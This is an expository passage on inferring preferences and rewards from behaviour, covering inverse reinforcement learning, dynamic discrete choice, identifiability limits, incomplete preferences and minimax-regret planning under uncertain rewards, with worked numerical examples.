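A person acting over many steps may accept a low reward now to get a higher one later. Suppose a courier can serve a near customer for a reward of 8 at once, or a far customer for an unknown reward R two steps later, and her discount factor is 0.9. If she sets off for the far customer and never makes mistakes, 0.81R must be at least 8, so R is at least about 9.9. To infer this, the observer had to value the whole trip. In a larger problem, he has to work out the best plan for each reward function he considers, which takes far more computation than comparing two pieces of fruit.

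Economists solved a problem of this kind in the 1980s. John Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. Rust's method, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, applies the logit formula to long-run values:

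Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first sum is over the possible next states s′ and the second is over the actions a. Q is the value of an action including its consequences, and V is the expected value of being in a state, given that the person will see her random errors before she acts. She chooses action a with probability exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s).

Rust had about ten years of mileage and replacement records for 104 buses. He assumed that running costs rise with mileage and that a new engine has a fixed cost. He solved the equations for each trial set of costs, adjusting the costs until Zurcher's decisions were as probable as possible. This gave a single best estimate of each cost, with a margin of error. A version in which Zurcher looked ahead fitted the records significantly better than one in which he compared the price of an engine with a single month's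 running costs. Rust chose the discount factor himself because the records contained too little information to estimate it precisely.

AI researchers took up the problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Russell reasoned that a short reward function can often explain complicated behaviour. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning can learn something about when she wants coffee. But the robot shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself, so its designer has to make it treat what it learns as information about her reward function.

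In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally and that the observer knows how actions change the state. Each action she could have taken but didn't gives an inequality like the one for the courier. Many reward functions satisfy all these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, because then every action is as good as any other. To choose a single one, Ng and Russell looked for the function that maximized the total margin by which her actions beat the next-best ones, with a penalty for large rewards. In a test on a grid of 25 squares with a reward in one corner, they recovered a function close to the true one.

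### Distributions over rewards and routes

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir kept all the candidates and gave each one a probability. They started with a prior distribution over reward functions and a record of what the person did in each state. Like the lunch helper, they assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if she acts optimally afterwards. There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so their algorithm samples from the updated distribution, using a random walk designed to spend more time at the more probable reward functions.

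For the courier, suppose R is equally likely to be 12 or 6 and β is 0.5. The far trip is worth 9.72 or 4.86, against 8 for the near one, so she would choose the far trip with probability 0.70 if R is 12 and 0.17 if R is 6. After seeing her choose the far trip, the observer should give R = 12 a probability of about 80%. The average of R rises from 9 to 10.8, so the expected value of the far trip is 8.76. A robot that takes over her job without learning anything more should now choose the far trip too.

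This last step uses the averaging result. In Ramachandran and Amir's tests on randomly generated MDPs, their method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. A designer who expects the robot to learn more later should keep the whole distribution, because the average doesn't show how much is still unknown.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the noisy-choice idea to whole routes. They used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each road by features such as its type, speed and required turns. Many probability distributions over routes match the drivers' average total for each feature, so they chose the most spread-out one, which has the highest entropy. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a route under this distribution is proportional to exp(its total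 reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The method produces a weight for each feature and a probability for each route.

The maximum-entropy model and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model can give different probabilities when some turns leave more routes open than others. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport. One starts with a left turn. The other two start with a right turn and split at a later junction. In the Bayesian model, the driver is equally likely to turn left or right at first, so the left-hand route has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3. Rust's equations also give 1/3 if there is no discounting, because having two options at the later junction adds ln 2 to its value.

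The most likely routes under Ziebart and his colleagues' model matched about 79% of the distance that drivers covered, compared with 72% for the fastest routes. A model that treated each turn as a separate choice reached about 77%, so modelling whole routes helped only a little. The comparison with the fastest routes is better evidence that drivers cared about more than time.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

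All of these methods existed by 2008. Since then, researchers have paid more attention to the mistakes people make when they choose. Most IRL methods assume that people choose optimally or that their errors are random. A courier who chooses the near customer may care little about the far one, or she may not be looking two steps ahead. An observer who assumes that she plans perfectly will conclude that she cares little about the far customer, even if she only failed to plan ahead.

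Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and imperfections in decision-making together. They instructed language models to play 24 characters with different priorities in three games where a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The researchers estimated a weight for each of these four goals. They also estimated a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, how precisely choices followed values, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and the rate of lapses, which are choices unrelated to the values.

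Suppose the colleague in the lunch example has lapses, taking a fruit at random 20% of the time and otherwise following the logit formula with β = 4. She would take the banana with probability 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.1 = 0.685 if she loves bananas, and 0.258 if she doesn't. Seeing her take one raises the probability that she loves them to 73%, compared with 79% without lapses. A banana's expected value is then 0.74, and the helper should still buy bananas.

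Abels and his colleagues found that estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. A model of behaviour fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. But preferences estimated from 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict what the language models did in the games. Other researchers have used random utility to estimate language models' attitudes to risk. Developers also commonly use the formula to train language models from people's comparisons of answers.

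The estimated weights broadly matched the priorities in the instructions, but they varied between games and between language models. A character instructed to care about the environment might therefore get a different environmental weight in each game. Someone delegating decisions to a language model could use one game to roughly forecast its choices in another, but would need to check the forecast before relying on it.

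## What choices cannot reveal

More games would make estimates like these more precise, but an observer could know exactly what someone will do in every situation and still not know her reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Often it isn't identifiable, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, mistakes can look like preferences, and the observer may be wrong about how the person makes decisions.

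### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An observer can rule it out by assuming that the person cares about something, but many other reward functions still fit the same behaviour.

Consider again the courier who turns down a reward of 8 from a near customer because the far trip, with its reward of 12, is worth 9.72 to her. The far trip takes her from the depot to the main road, and then to the far town, where she makes the delivery. Now suppose she also gets a reward of 9 for setting off and −10 for driving from the main road to the town. The trip is still worth

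9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 12 = 9.72

One courier only wants to make the delivery. Another wants that too, but also loves setting off and hates the second half of the drive. The two couriers will make the same choices.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this kind of change in 1999, under the name of potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

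r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the main road has a potential of 10 and the depot and the town have potentials of 0. The courier gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 by reaching the road and loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. Over a whole history, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where she starts. Shaping therefore never changes which policies are best, whatever the transition probabilities are. Designers sometimes use it to reward a robot for progress without changing its best plan.

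If the courier never makes mistakes, the observer learns even less from her choices, because a delivery reward of 50 or 1,000 would also explain the far trip. If she makes random errors, the observer can learn from how often she makes them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for several kinds of data, what an observer still wouldn't know with an unlimited amount of it.

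| What the observer sees | What he still can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Every best action of a perfect planner in every state | Any rewards that make the same actions best |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each action in every state | Rewards that differ by shaping, or by how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Rewards that differ by shaping with one potential for all starting states, or only in steps nobody can reach |
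| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete histories | The same as for noisy comparisons, and also the overall scale |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | Rewards that differ only in impossible steps |

The results for noisy choices assume that the observer knows how noisy they are. Someone who compares histories without error always picks the better one, whether it is better by 1 or by 4, so an observer can't tell how much better it is. Someone who makes errors, with a rationality parameter β of 0.5, picks the better history 62% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 4, so an observer who knows β can infer the difference from how often she errs.

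This ambiguity is often harmless. A robot that takes over the courier's job under the same conditions only needs a reward function that makes the right policies best, and any type of data in the table would provide one. Error-free comparisons of histories might not, since they only rank the histories, and a ranking isn't enough to identify the best policies when outcomes are uncertain.

But conditions may change. Suppose the far customer is at home half the time. A courier who gets 12 for finding him in and 0 otherwise will behave like one who gets 6 for every visit. If a robot observes the first courier but learns the second's reward function, then moves to a town where customers are in 90% of the time, it will value a visit at 6 instead of 10.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward for an action can be wrong by any amount once the probabilities of its results change. A designer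 can avoid this by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but that assumption would be false for the first courier.

### Watching someone in different situations

The observer can also learn from a change in conditions. Suppose the courier becomes less patient and her discount factor falls to 0.8. If she cares only about the delivery, the far trip is now worth 0.64 × 12 = 7.68, and she should switch to the near customer. With the shaped rewards, the far trip is worth 9 − 8 + 7.68 = 8.68, and she should keep making it. If the observer sees her switch, he can rule out the shaped rewards.

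*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) develops this idea for people who follow the noisy-choice model over many steps. If there are ten states with four actions each, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers. The probabilities of the four actions in a state add up to 1, so the observer learns only 30 independent numbers. The ten that remain unknown are how much the person values being in each state. Her choices depend on both what she gets now and what she expects later, and the observer can't separate the two.

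The choices of two people with the same reward function, but different discount factors or transition probabilities, can provably reveal that function up to a constant if their situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if some shaping in the first situation changes the rewards in exactly the same way as some shaping in the second.

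This happens to the courier, who makes only one real decision. If we add 0.72 to her reward for setting off, subtract 1.7 from the second half of the drive and add 1 to the delivery, the value of the trip doesn't change at a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.8. At 0.7 it does change, but only by

0.72 − 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.02

A third discount factor would therefore settle the matter in theory, but the observer would need an enormous number of trips to notice such a small difference. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the rewards when the situations are too similar. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends their analysis to three people in different situations.

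A deadline can also provide the variation. People often choose differently as their time runs out, and Cao and his colleagues showed that these changes can be enough to reveal their rewards if the rewards stay the same. The observer also has to know the reward at the end, and the person's possible actions have to lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states.

Economists had already found similar results for dynamic discrete choice. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone can't determine the discount factor, because for any discount factor, some reward function will fit the choices. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that economists can recover the rewards if they know the discount factor, the distribution of the errors and the reward for one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, the last of these comes from assuming that a new engine costs the same whatever the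 mileage of the old one. That assumption is reasonable for engines, but many decisions include no action whose reward is so easy to fix.

### Preferences or mistakes?

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns her preferences into actions. Suppose a colleague takes a banana every day from a bowl of apples and bananas. She may prefer bananas and choose sensibly. She may prefer apples and always take the fruit she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take bananas out of habit.

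Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour has explanations of all three kinds. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. The first planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The second always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The third planner's actions don't depend on rewards, so any reward function fits, including one that is zero everywhere. Watching her in more situations doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because each can fit whatever she does in every situation.

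The noisy-choice model has the same problem if β can be negative. Suppose a helper who buys the colleague's lunch knows that the two fruits differ in utility by 0.25, but has no idea which she likes better. He thinks there is a 90% chance that β is 4 and a 10% chance that it is −4. Over several months she takes a banana on 73% of days. He would expect this rate if she prefers bananas and β is 4, but also if she prefers apples and β is −4. He should therefore be 90% sure that she prefers bananas, and observing more of her choices won't make him any surer.

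Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the two explanations are about equally simple, because reversing a planner and its reward function adds little more than two minus signs.

Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanations. Any explanation determines what the person does, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. The three artificial explanations need only that program and a few more lines. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this makes its program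 longer.

They also concede that these lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation.

People don't always agree on what counts as a mistake, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who sees someone make the usual pair of choices has to decide whether that person made an error or cares about something that expected utility leaves out, such as the disappointment of giving up a sure thing and winning nothing.

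### Breaking the tie

Yet people judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from behaviour alone. Even a modest assumption can help a great deal. Suppose the helper assumes that his colleague would rather eat an apple than go without lunch, a difference of 0.65 in utility. If β is 4, she will take the apple 93% of the time, and if it is −4, only 7% of the time. Seeing her take the apple a few times would make him almost certain that β is positive. If he also assumes that β is still positive when she chooses between fruits, he can be almost certain that she prefers bananas.

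Another way to break the tie is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

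If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, provided he knew what the program's variables stood for. Working that out is much harder for a human brain, where nobody has labelled the variables. Asking Alice would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and the observer would have to assume that she answers honestly.

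### The wrong model of the chooser

In practice, an observer usually picks one model of how people choose and hopes it is close enough. The results in the table also depend on the model being right, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely plan perfectly or choose with exactly the kind of noise the models assume.

Some errors in the model matter little. If the colleague takes bananas on 73% of days, the helper will infer a difference in utility of 0.25 if he assumes a β of 4, or 0.5 if he assumes a β of 2. The wrong β gives him the wrong size for the difference, but as long as the β he assumes is positive, he will still know which fruit she prefers.

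An error in the discount factor can matter more because it compounds with each step. Suppose the courier is indifferent between a reward of 8 now and a customer twenty steps away. If her discount factor is 0.9, that customer must be worth about 66 to her. An observer who thinks it is 0.95 will infer only about 22. He has overestimated her discount factor by less than 6% but underestimated the customer's value by about two thirds.

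Rare mistakes can cause errors of any size. Suppose one dish in the canteen makes the colleague ill, and has a utility of −5 for her, far worse than no lunch. With a β of 4, she would almost never choose it over an apple on purpose, but she picks it up by accident 1% of the time. A helper whose model doesn't allow for accidents will infer that it is worse than an apple by

ln(0.99/0.01) / 4 = 1.15

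and give it a utility of −0.5. He would get the same answer if the true figure were −50. He might then buy her a mystery lunch with an 80% chance of her favourite meal and a 20% chance of that dish, which he values at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, more than an apple's 0.65. Its true value to her is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

More data can make the helper more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose bananas are worth only 0.3 to the colleague, but she takes one five days in a row because the bowl is dark and she grabs whatever is on top. If the helper treats the five choices as independent, uses β = 4, and starts with even odds that bananas are worth 0.9 or 0.3 to her, he will end up more than 99% sure that she loves bananas. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such false confidence can lead to disastrous decisions.

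### What uncertain decisions reveal

Decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about a loss function than obvious ones do, as the heart attack example showed, but they still don't reveal all of it. In another example from Laidlaw and Russell, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms of a dangerous disease but no test result.

Her loss function has four entries, one for each combination of quarantine or release with a sick or healthy traveller. Only one number affects her decisions:

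c = (extra loss from a needless quarantine) / (that loss + extra loss from a wrongful release)

where each extra loss is measured from the right decision for that traveller. Extra losses of 1 and 9 give the same c as 100 and 900, so an observer can learn the trade-off but not how much either mistake matters to her compared with anything else.

Decisions under uncertainty can also expose some kinds of mistakes. Suppose a doctor ignores a blood test, treating every patient with severe chest pain for a heart attack and sending home every patient with mild pain. For patients with severe pain, the risk of a heart attack is 20% overall, 50% with a positive test and 5% with a negative one. For patients with mild pain, it is 10% overall, 40% with a positive test and 2.5% with a negative one. An observer who thinks she uses the test will see her treat patients with a 5% risk and send home others with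 a 40% risk, which no value of c can explain. Once he realises that she ignores the test, he can conclude that c is between 0.1 and 0.2.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell rule out a perverse doctor by assuming that the doctor makes the best decisions she can with the evidence she uses.

### Estimating both at once

In their October 2026 study of language models, Abels and colleagues assumed less about mistakes by estimating decision errors along with preferences. They still ruled out perverse explanations by assuming that neither their version of β nor the weights on payoffs and the environment could be negative. They also made the sizes of the main weights add up to 1, since doubling them all would otherwise have the same effect as doubling β.

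Researchers tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games of one to five rounds. In the first, players contribute to a public good; in the second, they contribute to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The partner followed a fixed rule that the researchers disclosed in the prompt, so a wrong guess about the partner was less likely to be mistaken for a preference. Each game had 500 scenarios with different stakes and payoffs. A language model played 100 of them ten times in each character, which showed how consistent its choices were, and the other 400 once.

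To see how varying the payoffs reveals preferences, suppose that in the last round of the public goods game each token contributed costs the player 0.6 overall and gives the partner 0.8. A player who cares only about the two payoffs should contribute if the share of weight on the partner's payoff, θ, satisfies

0.8θ > 0.6(1 − θ)

so θ has to be above about 0.43. Changing the payoffs moves this threshold. In an earlier round, a refusal to contribute might also mean that the player isn't looking ahead. The researchers' method gives a probability to each combination of weights and decision errors, so the estimate of θ takes this possibility into account.

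The joint model predicted new choices better than a model that assumed perfect planning, and better than one that kept the instructed preferences and estimated only the decision errors. Estimating preferences and estimating errors therefore both helped, although good predictions don't show that the model divided the behaviour correctly between the two.

Comparing the estimates with the characters' instructions provides a partial check. Across all the weights, the correlation between the instructed and estimated values was 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But the method was better at detecting strong priorities than moderate ones. Characters instructed to give payoffs a weight of a third had an average estimate of 0.47, and those instructed to give them a weight of a half had an average of 0.48.

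The researchers also ran the language models without a character. In standard economic tests, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, they earned more for themselves than the tests predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference.

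When language models played a character told to care only about the environment, their estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a shared loss, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the shared resource game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in the third game, choices in that game may have revealed less about the environmental weight, or the researchers' model may have described the decisions badly. Abels and his colleagues accept that estimating preferences and errors together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

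## Deciding with a set of possible utility functions

When several utility functions fit someone's behaviour, an adviser may have no good basis for giving them probabilities, and without probabilities he can't average them. Suppose the fruit shopper can't say how likely she is to love bananas. Her adviser then has a set of two candidate utility functions. Both give the apple 0.65, but one gives the banana 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3.

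The same set could describe someone who isn't uncertain about anything but whose preferences are incomplete, leaving the two fruits unranked. Economists developed the mathematics of sets of utility functions to represent such preferences.

### Preferences without completeness

In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that at least one utility function still gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever a person prefers one lottery to another. But a lottery can have a higher expected utility without being preferred. If the function gives apples 0.65 and bananas 0.6, she may prefer apples or have no ranking of the two.

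Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok removed this ambiguity in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, U, instead of a single one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) credits them with necessary and sufficient conditions for representing a person this way. She considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q if and only if

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Her preferences still have to satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. The banana is better under one of the shopper's two candidate functions and the apple is better under the other, so she does not rank the two fruits.

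Different sets of utility functions can describe the same person. If two candidates both rank an orange above a lemon, so does any average of the two, and adding that average to the set doesn't change which rankings are unanimous. Doubling one candidate's utilities doesn't change them either. Ranking options by unanimous agreement avoids the scale problem because it never compares one candidate's utilities with another's, but it can leave many pairs of options unranked.

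### Unranked or equally good?

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from having no ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing between the military and the priesthood prefers neither career to the other. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary would make her prefer the military. If she still has no preference after the pay rise, the two careers weren't equally good to her.

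A set of utility functions reproduces this pattern. Suppose a biscuit adds 0.05 to the value of the shopper's lunch under both candidate functions. An apple with a biscuit is then worth 0.70 under both, more than a plain apple. But it is still worse than a banana if she loves bananas and better if she doesn't, so she has no ranking between the apple with a biscuit and the banana.

Philosophers disagree about what is happening in such cases. Some think there is a right ranking but the person can't work it out, so she can assign probabilities to the possible rankings and average over them. Others think the options can't be compared, or that "better" is too vague to settle the question. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She describes such options as "on a par".

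Choices alone may not show that a person has no ranking of two options. Bewley points out in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) that someone who has chosen one option either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch to the other. An observer who treats every choice as a preference will therefore never find a pair of options that the person can't rank.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an online experiment in which more than 1,300 participants compared gambles and could decline to choose. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid her according to what they predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. Someone who didn't know which gamble she preferred therefore had a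 reason to skip the question instead of guessing.

In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but such answers made up about 3% of all comparisons. When the same people had to choose every time, 95% reversed at least one strict preference they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti think these reversals may reveal gaps in preferences that people don't notice, though some could be mistakes.

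### Imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes

Bewley's own theory attributes incompleteness to beliefs. A person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose a walker assigns a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 10 to staying dry without one and 0 to getting wet. If she thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility between 3 and 6, so she can't rank it against carrying the umbrella.

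A second walker may know the chance of rain is exactly 0.6, so that leaving the umbrella is worth 4, but put the utility of carrying it between 3 and 6. She can't rank the two options either. A better forecast would help the first walker but not the second. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the first walker's condition indecisiveness in beliefs and the second's indecisiveness in tastes, and works out which axioms lead to each.

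Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether imprecise tastes or imprecise beliefs were the more common cause. Among participants who were unsure of the chance that the word would be a verb, 43% left at least one pair unranked, as did 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told people the exact probabilities, the share who left a pair unranked stayed the same. They concluded that the main cause was imprecise tastes, in this case for risk. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found choices that fit Bewley's theory and contradict models that assume completeness, so imprecise beliefs probably also matter in some settings.

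### Trading down without noticing

Someone who feels free to take either of two unranked options may end up with less than she started with. Suppose the shopper has an apple and a biscuit. She swaps both for a banana, and then swaps the banana for an apple. In each swap, she doesn't consider what she gets worse than what she gives up, but she ends up with an apple and no biscuit.

Bewley replies by assuming that a person keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. He calls this assumption inertia. Under it, the shopper would refuse the first swap and keep her biscuit. Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

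Inertia makes her lunch depend on what she starts with. If she has the banana, she will refuse to swap it for an apple and a biscuit. Inertia can also stop her from improving her lunch. If she has a plain apple, she will refuse a banana, even if a friend would later have given her an apple and a biscuit for it. She could instead remember what she has given up and never accept anything she likes less than one of those things. This would protect the biscuit in the first example and still leave her free to swap.

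### Maximin and minimax regret

An adviser who has to buy something can't always keep the status quo. One rule allows him to choose any option that is best under at least one candidate. A looser rule, which Aumann suggested, allows any option unless a single alternative beats it under every candidate. Suppose the shop also sells a fruit salad, worth 0.7 if the shopper loves bananas and 0.45 if she doesn't. It isn't best under either candidate, so the first rule excludes it. But neither the apple nor the banana beats it under both, so the second rule allows it. Both rules also allow the apple and the banana, so the adviser still has to choose between several options.

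Maximin usually gives a single answer. It chooses the option d with the highest worst-case expected utility:

max_d min_u EU(d, u)

The apple is worth 0.65 whatever happens, and the banana could be worth only 0.3, so he should buy the apple.

Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, define the regret of option d under candidate u as

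R(d, u) = max_d′ EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)

and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the shopper loves bananas, buying an apple costs her 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25. If she doesn't, buying a banana costs her 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35. Neither fruit has any regret in the other case, so the adviser should again buy the apple.

Neither rule uses probabilities. Suppose he learns that she is 80% likely to love bananas. The banana's average utility rises to 0.78, above the apple's 0.65, but he would still choose the apple under either rule.

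The two rules give different choices when the bruised apple is worth 0.55. Maximin still selects the apple, but minimax regret selects the banana because its largest regret is 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the apple.

Minimax regret can also favour leaving the choice to chance. With the original apple, the vending machine that drops either fruit with equal probability has an expected regret of 0.125 if she loves bananas and 0.175 if she doesn't. Its largest regret is 0.175, lower than the apple's 0.25. Averaging would never rank the machine above both fruits, because its average utility is always halfway between theirs. The best machine would drop a banana about 42% of the time, with a largest regret of 0.146. These regrets are averages taken before the fruit drops, so she could still get the wrong fruit and lose 0.25 or 0.35.

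Wang and Boutilier find the largest regret in bigger problems by taking each ordered pair of options and looking for the utility function under which the second beats the first by the most. If the limits on the utilities are linear, each search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers can solve quickly. Ten options require 90 linear programs.

### Planning when rewards are imprecise

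A plan for many steps is harder to check in this way. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, studied MDPs in which the designer knows only limits on the rewards. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f, which give the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. Multiplying these by the rewards r and adding up gives the policy's value, r·f. The problem is then

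min_f max_g,r (r·g − r·f)

An imaginary opponent chooses a reward function r within the limits, and a rival policy g, to maximize the loss from f.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer knows only that the far customer's reward is between 6 and 12. The delivery has a frequency of 0.81 on the far trip, so that trip is worth between 4.86 and 9.72, while the near trip is worth 8. The largest regret is 1.72 for always going near and 3.14 for always going far. The policy that minimizes the largest expected regret goes far on about 35% of trips, which reduces that regret to 1.11.

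Planning software usually works backwards one step at a time, but this would make the opponent too powerful by letting it choose new rewards each day. Suppose the robot goes near on Monday and far on Tuesday, and ignore discounting. The opponent would make the far customer worth 12 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, for a total regret of 1.72 + 3.14 = 4.86. If the reward is the same on both days, the largest possible regret is 3.14.

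Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of reward functions that the opponent might choose, and find the best policy against that list. They then search for the reward function that is worst for this policy, add it to the list, and repeat both steps until the search finds nothing worse. Finding the policy is quick, but the search has a yes-or-no unknown for every state and action, so exact solutions are practical only for small MDPs.

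A faster approximation had an average error well below 10% in tests. When it was used to plan how to share computing resources between two servers, a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, each calculation took less than three seconds.

Later work tried to avoid repeating the search. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) list the policies that are best for at least one possible reward function. They found that using a small part of this list could make the calculation much faster and still give close approximations. The full list is usually too long to be useful, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* they add and remove policies as they learn more about the rewards. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) finds the list by working out which reward functions make each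 policy best.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) returned to the step-by-step approach for problems where both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. The method is exact if the uncertainties are independent, because the opponent can then choose each one separately. If the uncertainties are related, as with the same customer on Monday and Tuesday, planning over several steps at once gives better answers but takes longer.

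### Preference-robust optimisation

Operations researchers have developed a similar approach for choices involving money, called preference-robust optimisation. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that meets conditions such as being averse to risk and preferring certain lotteries to others. In its simplest form, the problem is to find

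max_x min_u E[u(the amount that plan x pays)]

The plan might be a way of dividing savings among investments, which is the example in a 2011 draft of their paper.

A few conditions can settle a surprising number of choices. Suppose an investor values an even chance of $200,000 or nothing at $40,000, which therefore has utility 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows nothing else about her except that she is averse to risk, so each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Between $40,000 and $200,000, her utility can't fall below the straight line joining the two points, so $100,000 has a utility of at least

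0.5 + 0.5 × (100 − 40)/(200 − 40) = 0.6875

He can therefore recommend a guaranteed $100,000 over a 65% chance of $200,000, even though the gamble pays $130,000 on average. He couldn't recommend it over a 75% chance, because the gamble would then have higher expected utility under some of the possible utility functions.

If there are finitely many possible payments, each condition in this example is a linear inequality, and a linear program can find the worst candidate for a given plan. Armbruster and Delage's main result is a set of formulations that computers can solve efficiently to find the best plan under such conditions.

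In another version of the problem, they require the plan to be at least as good as a benchmark under every candidate utility function. They also compare plans by their certainty equivalents, the guaranteed payments that would be as good as each plan, and choose the plan whose lowest certainty equivalent across the candidates is highest. For the investor, a 65% chance of $200,000 is worth between $52,000 and $88,000, depending on the candidate. These amounts don't depend on how the adviser scales each utility function, but comparing them across candidates assumes that a dollar matters equally under each.

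### Worst cases or averages?

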